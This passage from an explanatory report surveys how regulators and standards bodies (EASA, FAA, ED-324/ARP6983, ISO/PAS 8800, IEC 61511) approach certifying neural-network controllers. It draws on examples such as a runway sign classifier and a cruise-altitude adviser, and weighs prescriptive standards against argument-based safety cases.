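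A proof over the whole operating region would avoid both difficulties for the property it covers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, so a developer can't yet count on the agency to accept this argument.

EASA studied this question with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA (2023). They applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. They concluded that formal methods can provide evidence on a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which matter for objectives in the concept paper. They also found that the tools need to scale better. Their report doesn't recommend any particular tool.

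Maintenance staff use the bearing network's estimates on the ground. The network is not a controller, and no decision based on its estimates changes its next input within seconds. ForMuLA therefore supports the claim that a network has a property, but not that the property makes a closed loop safe.

Two of EASA's limits matter more for controllers than the choice of method. At first, EASA will accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, which suits the controllers discussed here, and it will accept none at level A or B. The second limit would probably exclude collision avoidance, since a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, as Christensen and colleagues note. The guidance first covers systems that act with little or no human supervision in its proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August.

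Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards those domain-specific requirements.

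The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, first agrees on evidence with individual applicants, starting with low-criticality functions, and expects general standards to follow. It has also described six characteristics that developers should turn into requirements: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating region, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of the data. A verifier can help check behaviour and sensitivity. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so a proof can't replace measuring them.

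Both regulators are waiting for a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, from a committee formed in 2019. In August, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are to follow in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

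### How far have approvals come?

The most detailed public attempt to fit a neural network into DO-178C concerns a camera system that reads airport signs. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes three planned versions of the system built around the same network. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot (level D), the second can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign (level C), and the third helps steer an autonomous aircraft (level A or B).

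For the first version of the system, the researchers went through the 11 development and verification objectives that apply at level D and concluded that a developer could meet all of them. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, so that colleagues could review them like written requirements. The network's average precision was above 99%, and the requirement was 95%.

The evidence was thin, as they acknowledge, because they wanted to demonstrate the method rather than run a full test campaign. Only 50 of the images were real, and the rest came from a flight simulator. If each real image shows one sign, even 50 correct answers could not rule out an error rate of almost 6% by the 3/n rule, so they would not quite show 95% precision.

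Dmitriev and colleagues had difficulty with structural coverage and the most detailed requirements at level C and above. They were considering remedies that include scenario testing, new coverage measures for neurons, and a second, dissimilar component that would let the network stay at level D. Formal verification is not among them, and it would be hard to apply to a camera network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a later upgrade to level C that combines changes to the system's architecture with assurance methods specific to machine learning.

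The FAA has gone further with a real product, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing, as do the ACAS Xu copies and the networks that imitate model predictive control. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions and training, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved a document that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules.

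This is the closest precedent for a supervised controller, but the function is only at level D, the pilot makes every decision, and the approved document settles which evidence counts without certifying an aircraft. Approval still took more than a year of work with the FAA, according to Kyle Ford of Collins, who spoke on a panel reported by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*.

Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that Europe's first approvals were likely to be for runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection. Daedalean was seeking level C approval for two camera systems that detect other aircraft. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that regulators had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept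 paper* later mentioned early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detector. There seems to be no public report that any of these systems has been approved, and none of them steers the aircraft.

A monitored controller may have an easier route to the higher assurance levels. The monitor is a few inequalities in ordinary code, which engineers can trace to requirements and verify under DO-178C and DO-333, even at level A. The network could then have a lower level. The developer would have to justify this carefully, since EASA doesn't grant a reduction just because a network is part of a larger system. The monitor would have to be independent of the network, and the fallback would need full assurance at the higher level.

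### Cars, process plants and other machines

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument, so a safety case of this kind would fit its format.

In the process industry, IEC 61511 covers *safety instrumented systems*, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues point out that the standard does not consider neural networks for these systems. A network could still control a cooling plant in normal operation, with a conventional safety system to shut the plant down if the water gets too hot. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the conventional system.

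Two documents apply across industries. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. This is useful, but robustness is not the same as safety, as explained earlier. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC set out to develop a successor with requirements, TS 22440.

| Document | Formal proof | Other evidence | Status in late 2026 |
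|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Allowed in place of some reviews and tests | Traceability, tests on the real hardware | In use, written for conventional software |
| EASA concept paper | Under study | Data quality, independent tests, generalisation bounds, explanations for users | Issue 2 published, Issue 3 proposed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | No final text yet | Data management, model verification, checks after integration | Draft, levels C and D only |
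| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommended for high-risk systems | Data checks, safety analysis, monitoring in service | Published |
| IEC 61511 | No route for networks in safety functions | Conventional evidence for the safety system | In use |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Method for robustness proofs | Outside its scope | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Recommended for high-risk systems | Guidance only | Published |

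None of these documents requires a formal proof about a network.

In the EU, the robot that drives towards a wall would be regulated as machinery. In 2026, lawmakers exempted machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable requirements for high-risk systems. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece critical of the change, notes that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, the robot's maker has no equivalent AI-specific legal requirements to build a safety case around.

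### Fixed standards or individual arguments?

A *prescriptive* standard lists the activities every developer must carry out and the evidence they must provide. Under the alternative, each developer argues that its own system is safe, and a regulator judges the argument.

The main advantage of a common standard is predictability. Developers know in advance what to produce, and regulators can recognise each other's decisions, as they do with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify twice, which could make learned functions too expensive to develop. A fixed list of required evidence also leaves developers less room to choose only what is favourable.

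The main objection is that a developer can complete every item on the list without showing that the product is safe. For example, a network can have 100% structural coverage and still behave dangerously between two test points. The FAA has a related concern that ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. Standards also take a long time to develop. Seven years after its formation, the committee has no published standard, and the first edition will leave out the levels to which most flight-critical controllers belong.

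The US alternative furthest along is a set of three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. For the robot, they would work like this:

- **Intent:** the requirement is the right one. Engineers show that v ≥ −2p, together with the rule against backing away, captures what "never passes the wall" means for this robot.
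- **Correctness:** the product meets the requirement under foreseeable conditions. The verifier's result and the evidence about the installed program belong here.
- **Innocuity:** anything the product does beyond the requirement is harmless. An example is the network's output for a reading of 12 metres, which the proof doesn't cover.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the three properties to a hypothetical level A system in their FAA-funded study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Networks trained by supervised learning use images from cameras on the nose and wings to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline after landing, and the autopilot steers using these estimates. The study connects hazards for the whole aircraft with requirements for the networks, which a checklist for software alone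 would not do. It is not FAA policy, and Paul and colleagues say the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical.

Critics of individual arguments can point to the confirmation bias discussed earlier and to the effort each argument takes. The FAA and Collins spent over a year on one advisory function, and a level A controller would need reviewers who understand aircraft dynamics, network verification and the limits of both. A regulator with few such reviewers may miss flaws in an argument or take too long to approve a sound one.

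Practitioners also disagree about how much has to change. Ford sees no need to reinvent assurance, because certifiers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report for the FAA, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Ford's view fits a cruise-altitude adviser, since a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. It is harder to defend for a controller that acts alone, because its rare behaviour matters more and tests are unlikely to find it.

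The two approaches can also be combined. The committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS, the argument-based method from York. For small supervised controllers, a future standard could prescribe the parts of the argument that hardly vary: a sound verifier, an independently checked certificate, a proved allowance for rounding and a record of the exact weights. The developer would then have to argue only the parts that differ between machines, such as the hazards, the plant model and the operating region.
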